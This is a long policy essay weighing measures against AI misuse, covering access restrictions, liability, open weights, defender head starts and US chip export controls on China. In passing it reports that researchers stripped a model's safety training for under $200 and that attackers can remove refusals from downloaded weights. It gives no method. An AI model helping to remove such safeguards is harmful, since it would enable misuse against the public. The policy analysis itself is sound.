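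That is well above the trial's upper estimate for mid-2025 models, which is a good reason to put materials first. There is a precedent in chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell note that export controls mostly cover dangerous chemicals and their ingredients, not information about what is toxic. But the 80% figure is invented, and real screening has gaps. Some suppliers may not screen, and a laboratory with its own DNA printer doesn't need to place an order. A model might also help an attacker find those gaps, or encourage more people to try.

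The tests support restricting the most detailed biological help as well. Most professional virologists have an institution that can vouch for them, so vetting can admit many of the people who need this help. A vaccine may take longer than the catch-up time, and nobody can reverse a pandemic or fully compensate for its harm. Even a small reduction in the chance of an attack may therefore justify some inconvenience to researchers. Defences are worth building too, including one that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests, which is sequencing genetic material in wastewater to spot a fast-growing pathogen early.

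### Software attacks

Vetting users is harder for software attacks than for virology, because software defenders far outnumber virologists and many work alone. It can still keep some criminals away from the strongest hosted models, but only until open-weight models catch up.

Whether defenders can use that time depends on what they are defending. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates, with critical infrastructure, where flaws can go unrepaired for years or decades. A water utility may be unable to stop its pumps to install a patch. The company that wrote its control software may have gone out of business, or a newer version may not work with the utility's other machines. Three months of early access could protect most browser users but leave the utility about as exposed as before.

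Nobody can enforce conditions on a downloaded copy of a model, so conditions on the target's side are more dependable. If a utility's pumps have no connection to the internet, a better exploit helps an attacker less. Victims can rarely prove which model an attacker used, which limits liability for developers.

Software attacks also vary in how reversible they are. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records in days. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches thermostats on and off until power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Sequencing is therefore the best main measure for widely used software that updates quickly, with a short access restriction to give defenders the head start. For old control systems, spending public money to replace and isolate them will probably achieve more than another month of restricted access.

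### Errors in hospitals and hiring

When the danger comes from a system's own mistakes, restricting who can use it can leave nearly all of that danger in place. Suppose a model reads scans from 5,000 patients with tumours and misses 50 of them (1%). Screening the hospitals for malicious users doesn't change that number. If a second reader catches 60% of the misses, 30 more patients get a diagnosis. Withholding the model from half the hospitals might even cause more missed tumours, if their doctors would do worse without it.

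A restriction based on skill is more useful than one based on intent, because a trained radiologist may notice an error that an administrator wouldn't. It still won't help with mistakes that look plausible to experts, which call for testing on the hospital's own patients and records of what went wrong. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit the automation of some high-stakes decisions until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines.

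Conditions should depend on the task as well as the sector. Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling a whole field such as hiring or insurance high-risk, because tasks within one field can differ from each other more than the fields do. The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks partly meets this objection.

Hiring errors also become more serious when many employers use the same tool. If five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about a 0.2% chance of being rejected by all five. If the employers share one tool that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 30%. Checking each employer separately wouldn't reveal this, because each one's error rate is still 30%. Someone has to compare results across employers, or the employers have to use different methods.

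Liability suits many medical errors because the patient knows which hospital treated her and the hospital has records. It suits hiring errors less well because a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI tool made a mistake. An employer can reconsider an application, but an overdose can kill, so a hospital needs stronger checks before the system acts. A job applicant needs an explanation and a way to appeal.

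### Lost jobs

Young workers provide the clearest sign so far that AI may be reducing employment. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In their first study, a year earlier, they used American payroll records and found a relative decline of 13%. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline in that study, and the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces tasks instead of assisting with them.

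The cause is disputed, partly because of the timing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Companies might have employed fewer junior programmers even without AI. The 2025 study tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same company. That removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a company's staff equally, but not of one that leads companies to cut junior programmers first.

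In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had disrupted the American labour market as a whole. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow effects, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability replaces many people. Employment can still fall sharply among some young workers without much effect on the total. If the affected workers made up 1% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.19%.

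Access restrictions are a poor response to job losses because there is no dangerous user to exclude. A company that replaces junior staff is using the model as its developer intended, and blocking its access would also deprive its customers of cheaper services. Liability is also a poor fit because a graduate who can't find work has nobody in particular to sue.

Distribution fits much better. A government can support unemployed graduates without proving that AI caused their unemployment, so it can act before economists agree. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could in principle leave people who lose their jobs financially better off than before. However, money doesn't replace the experience a junior job provides, and a profession that stops hiring beginners may later have too few experts. The cause of unemployment matters more for this problem. If high interest rates are to blame,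 junior hiring should recover as borrowing gets cheaper, but if AI is, professions may need another way to train people.

Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption could cause political instability that is harder to deal with than the first job losses. This is a reason to set up income support and training early, while few people are affected.

### Concentration of power

Access restrictions can make this risk worse. They usually protect against weak groups that would become dangerous with a powerful model, such as a small terrorist cell. A government or company that is already powerful may be on the approved list, or may even write it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of governments using AI to make repressive surveillance more effective. An identity check can confirm that a request comes from a real police force, but it can't prevent the police from abusing the system.

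Having fewer users reduces *N* in the formula for expected harm, but it may increase *L*, the loss if one of them abuses the model. If only the government and two contractors have a model that can find hidden messages or break into phones, journalists and opposition parties may be unable to get help protecting themselves, whereas if 1,000 organisations have it, some of those organisations may help them.

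Relying on a few suppliers also creates technical risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A flaw in one dominant model could likewise affect every product built on it. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that some safety research needs.

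Shevlane doubted that unrestricted release would solve this problem. Placing conditions on powerful users is more targeted. A law can ban some kinds of surveillance, require a warrant, and let courts and outside auditors see the records. Competition law and public computing can help more organisations build or study models. These measures need to be in place early, because a government that has taken control of the courts is unlikely to compensate its victims or give the power back.

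### Nonproliferation, resilience and adaptation

General positions on AI misuse give different weight to these tests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour *nonproliferation*, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They would let technology that mainly helps defenders spread widely, and restrict technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group, because cures take longer to develop than viruses and a defender has to find every hole while an attacker needs only one. They would track advanced chips and ban the release of weights for models with the skills of an expert virologist, but give vetted scientists access. They don't expect companies to keep their models secret from rival superpowers, so they aim their security measures mainly at terrorists and disloyal employees.

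Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would place the main defences, such as email filters against phishing and checks on dangerous biological materials, where attacks happen. Many of their proposals, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. Their cautious support for open models and competition is more contentious, and they accept that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

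Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it relies on a single barrier. If a leak or a cheaper training method breaks that barrier, a society that depended on it has little other protection. In the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that limiting access to advanced systems may help briefly. They are most wary of restrictions that respond to predicted harm, burden companies that didn't cause it, and bypass the normal lawmaking process.

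Bernardi and colleagues want societal adaptation to complement restrictions, and they divide it into three steps. A government can, for example, *avoid* an attack on the power grid by detecting intruders and punishing offenders, *defend* the grid by repairing its software, and *remedy* the damage with backup power and rapid repairs. Toner's adaptation buffer is the time available for these preparations.

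The most systematic case for graded access comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They would have public bodies sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use or download the models in the learning tier, while only vetted organisations could use those in the frontier tier, with records of what they did. Their rule is

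**X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)**

where *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted downloads, and *B* is the maximum allowed. *B* may never rise as capability *C*, autonomy *A* or the stakes of the field *D* increase, and may never fall as demonstrated safety *S* improves. Each factor suggests a tier, and the system goes into the highest one. A company therefore couldn't get the flaw-finding model into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid.

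Toh and Jain argue that testing a model before release isn't enough if people can download it, citing an experiment in which researchers removed a large model's safety training for under $200. They concede that their scheme would concentrate capability and that some developers would publish weights anyway. A broad middle tier and access for outside auditors would reduce the concentration but not remove it.

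The positions agree on more than their names suggest, and all of them support screening DNA orders, for instance. They differ mainly in their empirical assumption about whether defenders can keep up once attackers have the same capability. If defenders can keep up, withholding the capability mostly delays the repairs, but if they can't, wide access leads to attacks that preparation can't stop in time.

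Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence in the essay comes from automated bug-finding tools. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the first internet worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The number of flaws that Glasswing's partners found and the slow pace of open-source repairs are consistent with both the defensive advantage and a temporary disruption.

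For biology, the evidence favours Hendrycks and colleagues' view that defences arrive slowly, but the trial with novices gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that barriers outside the model matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defence alone is probably not enough, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a suicidal attacker. A country could therefore reasonably rely on resilience for most software and still restrict detailed help with engineered viruses.

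Toh and Jain's formula has no term for this balance. A very capable tool that writes and installs repairs could help defenders far more than attackers, but the formula would never allow wider access to it than to a weaker, otherwise identical tool. The more capable tool should spread widely under the rule that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

Nobody can be sure of the balance before a capability appears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security measures on demonstrated capabilities, while checking what practical barriers an attacker would still face. It also recommends preparing for the faster plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that arrives before anyone is ready is much worse than a testing programme that starts too early.

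## How do measures in one family change the effects of another?

Governments and developers usually use several measures at once, and each can change what the others achieve. One measure can *strengthen* another, *undermine* it, or *replace* it by preventing the same harm.

The earlier example of a $10 million expected loss illustrates replacement. Tighter permissions cost $3 million and saved the victims $7.5 million, so they were worth having. But if defenders have already used a head start to patch their systems, the expected loss is only $2 million. The same permissions then save $1.5 million, less than they cost. Adding up the measures' separate effects therefore overstates their combined effect. Overlapping measures are more valuable when the possible harm is catastrophic, because one may fail in a way nobody predicted.

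Identity checks strengthen monitoring, because they tie a suspicious request to a person the developer can ban. Restricting access undermines patching if it keeps the model from people who would have written the patches.

### Who can build defences

Restricting a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use another country's model, while a small hospital may have none of these options.

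With Commey's illustrative starting values, skilled attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of these attackers have the capability but only 50% of the defenders do, so in this case the restriction leaves defenders worse off relative to skilled attackers. It may still be worthwhile, because unskilled criminals have few substitutes and gain the most from open release.

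A head start for selected defenders helps only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If both times follow the simple random pattern that Commey assumes, the chance of this is

**P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)**

where *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders install protection, *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers take three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one wouldn't do noticeably better. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance to 20%. With these numbers, paying engineers to install patches strengthens the restriction far more than extending it would.

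Nobody has measured these rates for real attackers and defenders. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanently controlled access was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

### How liability changes access

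Suppose a developer can sell the flaw-finding model to anyone, which would earn it $5 million in profit and cause $10 million in expected harm. Selling only to vetted firms would earn it $2 million and cause $1 million in expected harm. If the developer pays for none of the harm, it will sell to anyone. If it has to pay for more than a third of the harm, selling only to vetted firms is more profitable. It might also add conditions, such as proof that customers own the code they scan. Liability can therefore partly replace a government rule about access.

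Liability can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose selling to everyone, rather than only to vetted firms, would also let small defenders prevent $12 million in losses. Selling to everyone would then be worth $7 million to society, and selling only to vetted firms $1 million. A developer liable for all the harm will still sell only to vetted firms, because it earns little from the losses that small defenders avoid. A subsidy for those defenders could make broader access profitable again.

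Developers can have commercial reasons to restrict access or to release openly, and neither choice is necessarily good for society. Commey notes that restricted access protects subscription income and gives the developer data about its users. Open release can win a developer market share while other people are harmed by misuse.

### How shared benefits change restrictions

Sharing benefits can strengthen a restriction by giving others a reason to accept it, as in the nuclear bargain.

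Suppose a country could spend $200 million to build its own unrestricted model and gain $70 million a year from it for ten years, a net gain of $500 million. If it instead accepts limits on what it builds in return for patches and hosted access worth $60 million a year, it gains $600 million over the same period. But if it expects the supplier to cut it off after five years, the offer is worth only $300 million, and building its own model looks better.

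A supplier's reliability therefore matters as much as how much access it offers. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 weakened confidence in American suppliers because customers abroad lost access within hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how US export controls extended from chips to model weights and then to whole models. A country that depends on American models may reasonably treat this history as a reason to develop alternatives.

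### What open weights do to other measures

Publishing a model's weights undermines several other measures because the developer can't control the copies people download. The developer can still vet customers of its hosted version, but an extortionist it rejects can download the model instead. People running their own copies can also ignore a rule that the model may scan only the user's own code.

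Governments have the same difficulty. China requires companies that offer AI services to its public to follow rules on content, privacy and labelling, and requires some of them to pass security assessments. Commey points out that these rules give China no power to recall copies of a model that people hold abroad.

Liability and benefit-sharing contracts become harder to enforce too, because people who download a model are often anonymous.

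Some safeguards still help after the weights are published. A skilled attacker can remove a model's trained refusals, but many opportunists won't know how or won't bother. A lack of computing power also limits some users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, according to Commey, so a small hospital could download the model but not run it. Cloud companies could check the customers who rent such machines, but this would be less reliable than having the developer control every copy.

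Open weights can also strengthen defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, and running the model on its own machines kept evidence about the attack away from outside companies. It afterwards recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and preparing a vetted model that defenders can run themselves. Commey suggests that a developer could also give identified emergency teams temporary access with fewer blocks and keep tamper-evident records. This could reduce the harm a restriction does to defenders without giving everyone the weights.

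### How many defenders should get early access?

In another example, with invented numbers, the right number of defenders depends on a different measure. A model can find 10,000 flaws in widely used software, and each defender with access fixes 20 a month. Each defender also has a 0.1% chance every month of leaking the capability, perhaps because someone steals a login. Rivals will catch up in six months, whatever the defenders do.

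Fifty defenders fix 1,000 flaws a month, so 4,000 flaws remain when rivals catch up. Two hundred defenders fix 4,000 a month and finish in about ten weeks. The larger group is more likely to leak the capability, but it leaves no flaws for rivals to exploit.

The result changes if the maintainers of the software can accept only 500 fixes a month in total.

| Defenders with access | Limit on fixes | Flaws fixed | Chance of a leak |
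|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 6,000 in six months | 26% |
| 200 | None | All 10,000 in 2.5 months | 39% by then |
| 50 | 500 a month | 3,000 in six months | 26% |
| 200 | 500 a month | 3,000 in six months | 70% |

When maintainers can accept only a limited number of fixes, the larger group fixes no more flaws than the smaller one and only adds to the risk of a leak. Even 50 defenders are too many, since 25 could supply that number of fixes with a 14% chance of a leak.

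Now suppose a government pays for more maintainers, who can together accept 1,500 fixes a month. Seventy-five defenders could then fix 9,000 flaws in six months, with a 36% chance of a leak. Paying maintainers, a distribution measure, makes wider access worth the risk, when it would otherwise be better to give fewer defenders access.

The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous and all defenders as equally careful, and it ignores the time users take to install a fix. In practice, a developer could start with the defenders who maintain the most important programs. But the example's limit on fixes is realistic, since Project Glasswing sent reports to open-source maintainers much faster than they released patches. A developer deciding whether to admit more partners should therefore ask maintainers how many more fixes they can handle.

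### Chip controls and the delay they caused

US controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, have affected several other measures. They limit access at an early stage by making it harder for Chinese companies to get the processors that train and run leading models.

The controls have held back China's supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the most powerful chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, performs about half as well as the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

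Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, so Huawei can't easily solve the problem by building more factories.

Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba partly blamed chip shortages for repeated slowdowns in research. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3. In November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free computing power for training.

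Yet the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones. Distillation and more efficient training probably explain part of this. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips. Trade records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Researchers also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. We therefore can't infer from the short lag in models how long the delay would be if the controls worked perfectly.

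*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it, but don't provide a way to do this. This weakness helps explain the leaks. An access restriction on chips therefore needs conditions on data centres to support it.

### Effects on other countries

As the controls tightened, Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An analyst estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power by November 2026.

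The November rule from BIS, the US export control office, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres must find out who owns their customers, a kind of condition that earlier controls lacked.

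The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion in these countries. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers may therefore have to apply for a licence.

Some disruption followed almost immediately. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve the Chinese company ByteDance, The Straits Times reports. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. BIS claims its rules have banned these rental services since 2023, although the older text didn't expressly say so.

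The United States needs these countries' help to detect smuggling. It has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has said it will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, so pressure may be working. But countries that find cooperation burdensome and get little from it have a reason to do as little as possible. Offering them reliable access to chips for their hospitals and universities could give them a reason to do more.

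### Domestic chips and open weights

The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to replace American chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that model succeeds, Chinese developers will have good evidence that they can train a leading model without Nvidia chips.

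This effort continued when the United States relaxed the controls. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable version of the H100. In January, BIS began reviewing applications case by case and capped shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. By May it had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but they held off on buying after guidance from the Chinese government.

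*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October. However, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without explaining why. Washington's approval of the sales could not make China willing to depend on American chips again.

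Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish weights, which undermines restrictions on models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers copied public language-model code projects to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copying per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers (about one extra copy every seven weeks) and by 0.012 among American developers (about one every 83 weeks). Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less computing power.

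These results don't show that the controls caused the change. Important models came out in the same years, and China had promoted open-source software before the controls began. Companies also publish weights for commercial reasons, as Meta did in the United States without facing a chip ban. But the explanation is plausible, because a developer that can't get enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still reach them by publishing the weights and letting them run the model themselves.

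Stricter chip controls can't take back GLM-5.3, so American developers that restrict their own models still have to plan for attackers using Chinese ones.

### Have the controls been worthwhile?

Critics argue that the controls reduced American influence and sped up the development of China's chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted China to remain reliant on American technology, although his company also wanted the sales. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS defended the January policy on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

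Supporters of the controls answer that China would have built its own industry anyway. In the report carried by Hindustan Times, Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, said Chinese leaders had already decided not to depend on democratic countries' technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues for keeping the controls, noting that the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China.

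Both sides can be partly right, because the delay and the substitution happen on different timescales. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* concludes that the controls both delay a Chinese alternative and make it inevitable. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. So this decade, Chinese chips will probably replace only part of the computing power that the controls deny China.

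The evidence that the controls delay China's gains in computing power is much stronger than the evidence about their net effect. Judging the net effect would require knowing how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls, and nobody has a good comparison. The net effect also depends on what other countries do with the extra time. A few years of slower Chinese progress could be worth facing a stronger competitor in the 2030s if they allow utilities to replace vulnerable systems or governments to agree on safety rules. Otherwise, the United States may have given up influence for a delay that protected few people.

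### In what order?

Securing the weights should come first, because a theft would undermine vetting, monitoring and every other condition on use. Work on repairs should start at the same time, since maintainers and utilities often need longer to prepare than a restriction lasts. Liability rules can influence how the developer releases the model only if they are in place before release. Agreements to share benefits, such as the Windfall Clause, are easier to reach before anyone knows who will earn the most.

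The developer can then admit as many defenders as maintainers can keep up with, and more as repairs speed up. Commey would tie this kind of early access to results, such as tested patches and support for organisations that can't install them alone. General hosted access can follow, with monitoring and limits on what the model may do, and the developer should publish the weights last, if at all.

This order leaves the choices that are hardest to reverse until people know more.

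| Choice | What can be undone | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | The developer can release it later | Attacks that excluded defenders would have prevented |
| Offering hosted access | The developer can close accounts or withdraw the model | Exploits that users have already obtained |
| Publishing weights | Hosting sites can remove the files | Copies that people have kept |
| Banning chip exports | The government can permit sales again | Much of the domestic industry that grew in response |
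| Cutting off foreign customers | The supplier can restore the service | The customers' knowledge that it can happen again |

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why reversibility is valuable. A model is equally likely to do $100 million of good or $60 million of harm each year, and one year of use will reveal which. Publishing its weights now brings an average benefit of $20 million a year. Hosting it for a year brings the same $20 million, but the developer can then withdraw it if it proves harmful. The average benefit rises to $50 million a year from the second year, because a harmful model would no longer be in use.

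Hosting loses some of this advantage if users need their own copies, or if a rival publishes an equivalent model during the trial year. It also helps little if the harm takes ten years to appear. Leaving a restriction in place can do harm too, so the developer should set a date for reviewing it. Commey would also reopen a release decision when a new foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, or defenders fail to install the protection they promised.
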